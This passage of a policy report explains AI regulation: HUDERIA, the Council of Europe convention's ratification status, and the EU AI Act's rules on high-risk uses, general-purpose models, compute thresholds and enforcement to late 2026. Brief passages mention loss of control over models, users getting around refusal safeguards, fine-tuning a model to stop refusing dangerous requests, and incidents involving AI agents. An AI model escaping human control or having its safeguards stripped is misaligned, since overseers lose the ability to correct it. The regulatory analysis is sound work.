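After this analysis, the team carries out triage to decide how much further work the system needs. If the likely impacts are insignificant, the team can stop. If they are serious, it may consult the people affected, carry out a fuller assessment and write a plan to reduce the harm. The team also considers "zero questions", HUDERIA's term for questions about whether anyone should build or use the system at all. One is whether existing technology or procedures would solve the problem better. For example, an employer with 12 applicants for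 a job might conclude that a manager could read the CVs instead.

HUDERIA therefore gives a risk profile and does not assign systems to fixed classes. This suits a treaty whose parties have very different legal systems, but it makes results hard to compare between organisations. A company that grades its own product also has an interest in finding the impacts insignificant, and the voluntary method does not require an outside check.

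### Signatures and ratifications

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed no other ratifications on 23 October 2026.

The 21 signatories at that date were the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states (including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine) and five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). No EU member state had signed in its own name.

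The treaty is not yet in force, although some web pages report that it is. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gave 1 November 2025 as the official date of entry into force and wrongly named the UK, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The UK and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

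The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

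## The EU's AI systems and high-risk uses

The Council of Europe's convention leaves governments to decide which AI is risky, but the EU's lawmakers made most of those decisions themselves in the AI Act. A company has to determine whether its product is an AI system, whether an exclusion applies, whether the Act bans the practice and whether the system is high-risk. For a bank that scores loan applicants with a statistical formula, the hardest of these questions is whether the formula counts as an AI system.

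### The OECD's wording in a statute

Article 3(1) of the Act repeats nearly all of the OECD's definition, including the test of inference and the four examples of outputs.

The EU and OECD definitions differ mainly in how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD says in a closing sentence that AI systems vary in both. The EU moved them into the definition itself, which covers a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". "May" makes adaptiveness optional, as it is under the OECD definition. Autonomy looks more like a requirement. The Act's preamble describes it as some independence from human involvement, which would exclude a tool that a person has to control at every step. But few products that infer anything would fail this test. The bank's software passes because it takes in an application and returns a score without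 help.

The definition's place in binding law matters more than its new wording, because a provider that misjudges whether its product is AI can now face a fine. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software must meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk, so the high-risk rules don't apply to a harmful program that is not AI.

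Under the preamble, the definition does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and inference must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling.

### Is logistic regression AI?

Suppose the bank wants to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have relied on for decades. The method adds up some facts about the applicant, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a probability:

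z = −1 + 0.9 × (missed payments in the past year) − 0.5 × (monthly income in thousands of euros)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and has missed no payments has a z of −2.5 and a 7.6% probability of default. One missed payment raises z to −1.6 and the probability to 16.8%. A bank that lends only when the probability is below 10% would refuse her the loan because of that missed payment.

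The bank's staff chose which facts to include and where to set the limit, but a computer found the weights of 0.9 and 0.5 by looking for the values that best fitted the records of past borrowers. The formula resembles a language model in this respect, although it has three learned numbers rather than billions. In a payroll program, by contrast, people write every rule.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude four kinds of system: those that improve mathematical optimisation, those that do basic data processing, those based on classical rules of thumb, and those that make simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They are excluded even though some can infer in a narrow way. The passage on optimisation gives linear and logistic regression as examples of well-established methods. The Commission reasons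 that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of use as a sign of this.

The bank could read this passage broadly, to mean that logistic regression is never AI and so the Act does not apply to the score. It could also read the passage narrowly, to mean that the exclusion covers only systems that speed up or approximate an optimisation problem, which is a different task from predicting who will repay a loan. The narrow reading fits the rest of the guidelines better because they count supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples with known answers, as an AI technique. Fitting a formula to repayment records is a standard example of supervised learning.

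The exclusion is hard to defend on the broad reading. Under Article 3(1), an AI system must infer, and the Commission accepts that these models do. The article doesn't mention how long a method has been in use, and age is a poor guide anyway because researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s. A bank could also leave the Act's scope by replacing a neural network with a logistic regression, while still refusing many of the same people. Simple formulas can discriminate too, for example if they include postcodes and so penalise people from neighbourhoods where an ethnic minority lives.

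The Commission has a reason to separate AI from simpler traditional software. The preamble calls for this distinction, and without it a trend line in a spreadsheet might count as AI. The bank's formula is also much easier to inspect than a neural network, because anyone can see how much a missed payment counts. But being easy to inspect is a better reason to reduce the duties that apply to the formula than to remove them.

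The later texts suggest that the score is AI. In July 2026 the European Union added an annex that sorts AI systems by technology, for use by the bodies that certify them. One category is machine learning systems that process structured data, such as the bank's table of borrowers. One example of a high-risk credit score in the European Commission's guidelines is a number based on payment behaviour and income, which closely matches the bank's score. However, both texts deal with products that are already AI systems, and neither defines what counts as one. The guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer. Until it does, the bank would be prudent to assume that its score is AI.

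### Military, security and research use

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Like the national security exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention, this one depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to a military system that police use for ordinary law enforcement and to a product sold for both military and civilian purposes. Unlike the convention, the Act does not require excluded security activities to respect human rights and democratic institutions, although other laws still apply.

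The Act excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The bank could therefore fit its formula to old records without following the Act, but this exclusion would not cover testing the score on actual applicants.

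The duties of deployers do not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. None of these exclusions applies to a bank that scores its customers.

### Risk and the banned practices

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition is standard in product safety, but a company rarely has to apply it to classify a system, because lawmakers judged the risk of whole categories in advance and wrote the results into the law. This makes classification easier for companies to predict, but it may place a fairly harmless system in a strict category or leave a dangerous one out of every category.

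The strictest category is banned practices. The European Commission lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Social scoring means judging people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A loan score based on income and missed payments is not social scoring, but one that also marked applicants down for their choice of friends would come much closer.

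The European Union added the ninth ban in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. It covers AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to generate such material, or if the system's capabilities or design make it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The second test can apply to a general image generator with weak filters, even if its provider never intended that use. This is a rare case in which the Act's rules for systems depend directly on what a system can do.

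### Safety components and regulated products

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers products regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that the product meets the legal requirements (a third-party conformity assessment).

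Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 introduced a purpose test, under which a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to reduce risks to people or property. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not count as having a safety function.

A building's lifts might use two AI systems. One monitors the doorway and stops the doors from closing on passengers. The other sends lifts to the busiest floors to shorten waiting times. The doorway system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The dispatching system only improves efficiency, so Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it.

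However, the provider must also consider what would happen if the dispatching system failed. The European Union kept the older rule that a component is a safety component if its failure endangers people, and Article 6(1b) gives that rule priority over the new exclusion. If a fault could make the lift move with its doors open, the dispatching system is a safety component even though its purpose is to save time. The amendment therefore narrowed the category less than the new purpose test alone would have.

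The Act is less clear about damage to property. The main definition of a safety component, in Article 3(14), includes components whose failure endangers property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A convenience feature that could damage a machine without injuring anyone therefore seems to fall outside the category.

The amendments made two other changes to this part of the Act:

- Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the conformity assessment condition if it needs an outside check only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.
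- Machinery moved to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The bank's score is not part of a lift or any other product in Annex I, so it can be high-risk only because of its use.

### Eight areas of listed uses

Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas.

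| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, inferring sensitive characteristics, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruiting staff, managing workers |
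| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk posed by travellers, helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

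A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if the Act lists its specific use. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses under conditions set out in the Act. High-risk systems are not illegal under the Act, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Other laws still apply, and the police, for example, also need permission under those laws to use facial recognition.

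Point 5(b) covers AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission explains that a score often determines whether someone can get a loan, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and that discrimination is a particular concern. Either purpose is enough, so a credit agency's system can be high-risk even if the agency only sells scores and another company decides whom to refuse.

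The bank cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a loan officer make the final decision. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it removed the other duties.

Some neighbouring uses fall outside point 5(b):

- detecting financial fraud, such as forged income statements;
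- setting the price of a loan, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness;
- monitoring borrowers after the bank has granted credit, for the bank's own risk management;
- assessing companies, as long as the system does not evaluate anyone's personal finances.

The Commission also leaves out credit that it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans. This exclusion is more debatable, because point 5(b) refers to creditworthiness in general and only the heading of point 5 mentions essential services. The practical effect may be small, because a system is still high-risk if the bank uses its score for both mortgages and travel loans, and a provider that claims its system serves only non-essential lending has to prove it.

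The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that financial firms have paid close attention to point 5(b) because strict rules already govern their models. Banking rules on credit models mainly protect the bank and its depositors from bad loans, but a score that predicts losses accurately can still be unfair to some applicants. The two sets of rules therefore address different risks, although a bank may feel that it is preparing the same paperwork twice.

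### The exception for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3). The exception is for systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, typically because they do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade;
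- improving work that a person has already completed, such as flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The European Commission says that fitting one of these descriptions is enough to qualify for the exception, with no separate test of whether the system is dangerous. This makes the exception easier to apply but ties it less closely to risk. A system can be exempt even if some risk remains, and a harmless system that fits none of the descriptions is still classed as high-risk.

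In one of its examples, the Commission would exempt an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. This reasoning depends on what the official does in practice. An official with a hundred cases to finish may read only the summary, and if it omits a serious symptom, that omission could determine the outcome of the claim.

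Providers assess whether their own systems are high-risk. They must record their reasoning before a system goes on the market and register it in an EU database, although the July 2026 amendments reduced the information they have to enter. National authorities can demand the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve judging them or predicting anything about them.

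The rule makes sense because the exception in Article 6(3) is for tools that do not affect the substance of a decision. A profile is already a judgement about someone, and an official who reads that an applicant is "unreliable" will find that hard to ignore.

The exception also does not apply when the system profiles someone other than the applicant. For example, an employer might use AI to detect when recruiters' decisions depart from company policy, which is one of the four permitted tasks. If the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and remains high-risk.

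The bank's score would not qualify for the exemption even without this rule, because it evaluates each applicant individually and the Commission would not regard that as procedural or preparatory. The score is also clearly profiling, because it uses personal data to predict whether someone will repay a debt, so the formula is high-risk if it is an AI system at all.

### General assistants and agents

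The intended purpose of a bank's credit-scoring system is obvious because the bank bought or built it for lending, but it is less obvious for a general assistant that can write poems, summarise reports and assess loan applications.

To determine an AI assistant's intended purpose, the European Commission proposes to look at everything the provider publishes about it, including instructions, advertising and terms of service. If the provider presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. The assistant would then be high-risk, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements show the assistant ranking job applicants.

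This stops a provider from avoiding the rules by staying vague. It also strains the text of the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends and distinguishes it from foreseeable misuse. The draft comes close to treating a use as intended because the provider did not rule it out. If the Court of Justice accepted that reading, many general assistants would be high-risk until their providers clearly ruled out high-risk uses in all their materials.

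Once a provider has excluded high-risk uses, responsibility can move to the customer. An employer that uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway has changed the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The original provider normally has to give the new one documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer could therefore become responsible for a system that it cannot properly examine.

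The European Commission assesses linked AI agents by their combined output. Suppose a bank replaces its lending department with four agents that collect documents, extract the applicant's income, calculate the score and draft a decision. Extracting a figure from a payslip might be a narrow procedural task alone. But if the agents' joint output materially influences the decision, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system, and the bank cannot exempt them individually. A separate tool that only books appointments would not be part of that system. Without this rule, a provider could split a high-risk system into small parts that each appear harmless.

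These rules for assistants and agents come from draft guidelines that the European Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026, before the July amendments became law. Secure Privacy, a compliance firm, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach even though the guidelines are not binding.

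### When the duties begin

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the products in Annex I from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were late. The European Parliament's research service found that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

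The bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses a high-risk credit score. This duty applies only to certain deployers and starts on 2 December 2027 too. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A bank that already scores its customers may have much longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system in use before the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private lenders have no such deadline. A bank could introduce its score in November 2027 and keep it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Lenders commonly refit their formulas as new repayment records come in, and the article does not specify whether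 changing the weight on a missed payment from 0.9 to 1.1 counts as a significant design change.

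## The EU's general-purpose models with systemic risk

The bank's credit score is high-risk because of what the bank uses it for. A large language model's customers may use it for almost anything, so the AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, with duties that do not depend on a particular use. Most developers of these models must document them, and all must publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

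Suppose a lab plans to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The lab's duties will depend mostly on the model's training compute.

### What counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of a variety of other systems. The definition applies whether customers download the model or use it over the internet. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release.

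The Act does not specify how many tasks a model must perform or how well, so "significant generality" is hard to apply. Under a rule of thumb in the preamble, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data through self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of the data without human labels.

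The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes speech and computer code. The Commission focused on language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so can perform a wide range of tasks.

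Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its consultation, but raised it to 10^23 because the extra models that the lower threshold would have covered came from academic and non-profit researchers.

For the lab's model, the usual formula of 6 × parameters × training tokens gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares the lab's model with two small models from the Commission's guidelines and with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The Llama figures, in the last row, are those Meta published in 2024.

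| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, little data | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Very small model, much data | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| The lab's model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

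The first two rows show that the preamble and the guidelines can give different results for the same model. The model with 3.8 billion parameters easily meets the preamble's rule of thumb on size but falls short of the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The model with 600 million parameters meets the guidelines' threshold but is too small for the preamble's rule of thumb.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. The European Commission would not treat a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because its abilities are too narrow. A model below the threshold still counts if it is unusually versatile. The lab's model is well above the threshold and can write about almost any subject, so it is clearly general-purpose.

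### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

The stricter duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever a company releases a better model, and the European Commission confirms that it is not fixed. A model that would have qualified easily in 2024 might not qualify if a lab released it today.

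A relative standard keeps the strictest duties on a small group of leading companies, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a stronger model appears.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and their customers. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

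For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software might pose a systemic risk, because every product built on it could have the same ability. The ability to write ordinary spam would not by itself make a model a systemic risk, since much weaker models can write spam too.

### Two ways into the category

Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent to a model that does.

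Developers and regulators are supposed to establish high-impact capabilities with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission has not yet specified which ones, so the practical test is the presumption in Article 51(2) that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that amount. The lab's model was trained with 63% of it, and would reach the threshold if the lab trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

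A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be in the category. If it matched the best models in the world, it would have high-impact capabilities whatever its compute. Article 52 requires developers to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities. But the Commission treats this duty as arising only when a model crosses the compute threshold or results from a very large modification of a model already in the category, so it might not find out about such a model below the threshold.

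Designation allows the Commission to deal with models that the threshold misses. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begin with the model's size: its parameters, its training data and its training compute. The rest of the annex covers:

- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
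- its results on benchmarks, and its autonomy, adaptability and access to tools;
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- its number of registered end users.

This route could matter for models that power AI agents, because the criteria include autonomy and access to tools. The criteria on reach let the Commission designate a model that is less capable than the leading ones but that thousands of companies depend on, since one fault could affect all of them.

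### What goes into the total

The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the lab has to keep counting after the main training run. The European Commission expects the total to include later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training examples that a model writes). If the lab generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

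The lab can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores the main model's answers. If the lab uses distillation, which transfers a "parent" model's abilities to the lab's own model, it can also leave out the parent's original training.

This last exclusion can make a large difference. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If the lab used those tokens as part of its training data, its total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would not count. This exclusion is reasonable because otherwise even a tiny model could cross the threshold if it learned from a large one. But a lab can use distillation to get closer to the abilities of a leading model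 while staying below 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can calculate training compute from its hardware instead of using the formula. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

Either estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. This is generous near the threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25.

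The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Any compute the company uses to improve the model after release counts toward the same total, so the model might cross the systemic-risk threshold a year later. This reading can also help companies. The August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 covers their whole life cycle, so it seems to apply to an upgraded version released in 2026 as well.

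### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long before they use them, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts. A company planning a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would have to notify the Commission before it finished training the model.

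The developer reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. In the notification, it can also argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the developer can support with benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, with forecasts of those results.

A developer that wants its model taken out of the category has to show that it doesn't belong there, and the European Commission considers both how far the model exceeds the threshold and what it can do. The Commission does not accept safeguards, such as training the model to refuse questions about explosives, as a reason to remove it. Safeguards are a way of managing the risk, and the category exists to make developers keep managing it. This reasoning is sound, since users sometimes get around safeguards.

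The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission rejects the argument, those duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, they end when the developer hears of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

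A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. Article 52 has no similar procedure for a model that entered the category by crossing the threshold, so such a model might stay in the category for years after falling behind its competitors.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or announced a designation.

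### The risks named in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are broad, so independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025 to set out how a company could meet them. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

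- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

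Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The European Commission includes risks to fundamental rights among them, but discrimination is not one of the four named risks. Article 3(65) may help explain why, because it requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination does not depend on such capabilities, since a bank can discriminate with a formula that has three learned numbers.

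According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires signatories to make particular people or teams inside the company responsible for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it is effective.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant companies have signed it. A company that has not signed must show that it complies in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. Only official technical standards can create a legal presumption that a company complies, so signing the Code does not create one. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose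 models by October 2026.

### Firms that modify a model

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the Commission set another indicative threshold in its guidelines. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If a software firm trained Llama 3.1 405B further on 100 billion tokens of legal documents, it would use about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.6% of the original total, so it would not become a provider. The threshold is a third of the original compute, which the firm would reach at about 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number would have been harsher on companies that adapt large models.

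If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. A company that modified the lab's 70-billion-parameter model would normally become a provider at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the lab kept its figures secret and the company could not estimate them, the company would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a threshold more than 60 times lower.

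After crossing the threshold, the new provider of an ordinary model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model has systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties to assess and reduce risk.

The European Commission admits that few modifications currently cross the threshold. The rule is also an imperfect way to identify changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A firm can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less than a third of the original compute, and that could increase the risk more than training it on trillions of tokens of legal documents would. Because the threshold is indicative, the Commission could still treat the firm as a provider, but the firm would have little warning from the threshold alone.

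### Open-source models

A developer that releases an ordinary general-purpose model as open source does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is based outside the EU, it also does not need a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, because releasing the weights reveals little about that data.

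The developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free. The European Commission would reject a licence that allows only research, or one that requires companies to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

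The developer also cannot make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if people can use the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data only for security.

None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The lab would qualify for them if it released its 70-billion-parameter model under a suitable licence, but a lab that did the same with a model above 10^25 FLOP would have the same duties as a company that kept its weights secret. The preamble justifies relaxing the transparency rules on the grounds that open release makes a model easier for outsiders to inspect. But the developer also cannot take back an openly released model or stop others from removing its safeguards, which strengthens the case for assessing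 the risks before release.

### Is compute a good test?

Companies can estimate training compute in advance, so regulators can start talking to a developer before the model is finished. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and two companies that follow the same accounting rules should get similar figures for the same training run. A benchmark would be harder to agree on, and developers could train their models to do well on it.

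The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. A developer that trains inefficiently can exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold with a mediocre model, and compute doesn't measure what a model can do with tools after release. According to the AI Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*), people may better understand the full range of a model's capabilities once it is on the market.

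These weaknesses would matter less if compute only decided which models the Commission examined more closely. The Act allows for that, because developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But without official benchmarks, classification in practice depends heavily on compute alone. Developers must meet the full set of duties for a model above the threshold unless they persuade the Commission otherwise, and a model below it may receive no attention.

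The threshold is also fixed at 10^25 FLOP, while high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. Each year more models are likely to exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced. The procedure for contesting the label, which was meant for exceptional cases, could therefore become routine.

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without reopening the AI Act by adopting a delegated act, a type of EU law that the Commission makes under powers in an existing law and that the Parliament or the member states can block.

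Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to revise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

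Raising the compute threshold alone would solve only part of the problem. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which is reasonable for a model from 2024, but it would also exclude a far more capable model trained more recently with the same compute. The Commission would need benchmarks or more frequent designations to cover that model, so it makes little sense to revise the threshold while postponing work on the other criteria.

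The official text still had the 10^25 threshold on 27 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it will try technical discussions with companies first.

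The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. The Commission has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build on a model and believe its developer has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

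In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to get their advanced models under control and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have recalled a model or fined a developer.

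Critics think enforcement has been too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people to evaluate models from many of the world's richest technology companies.

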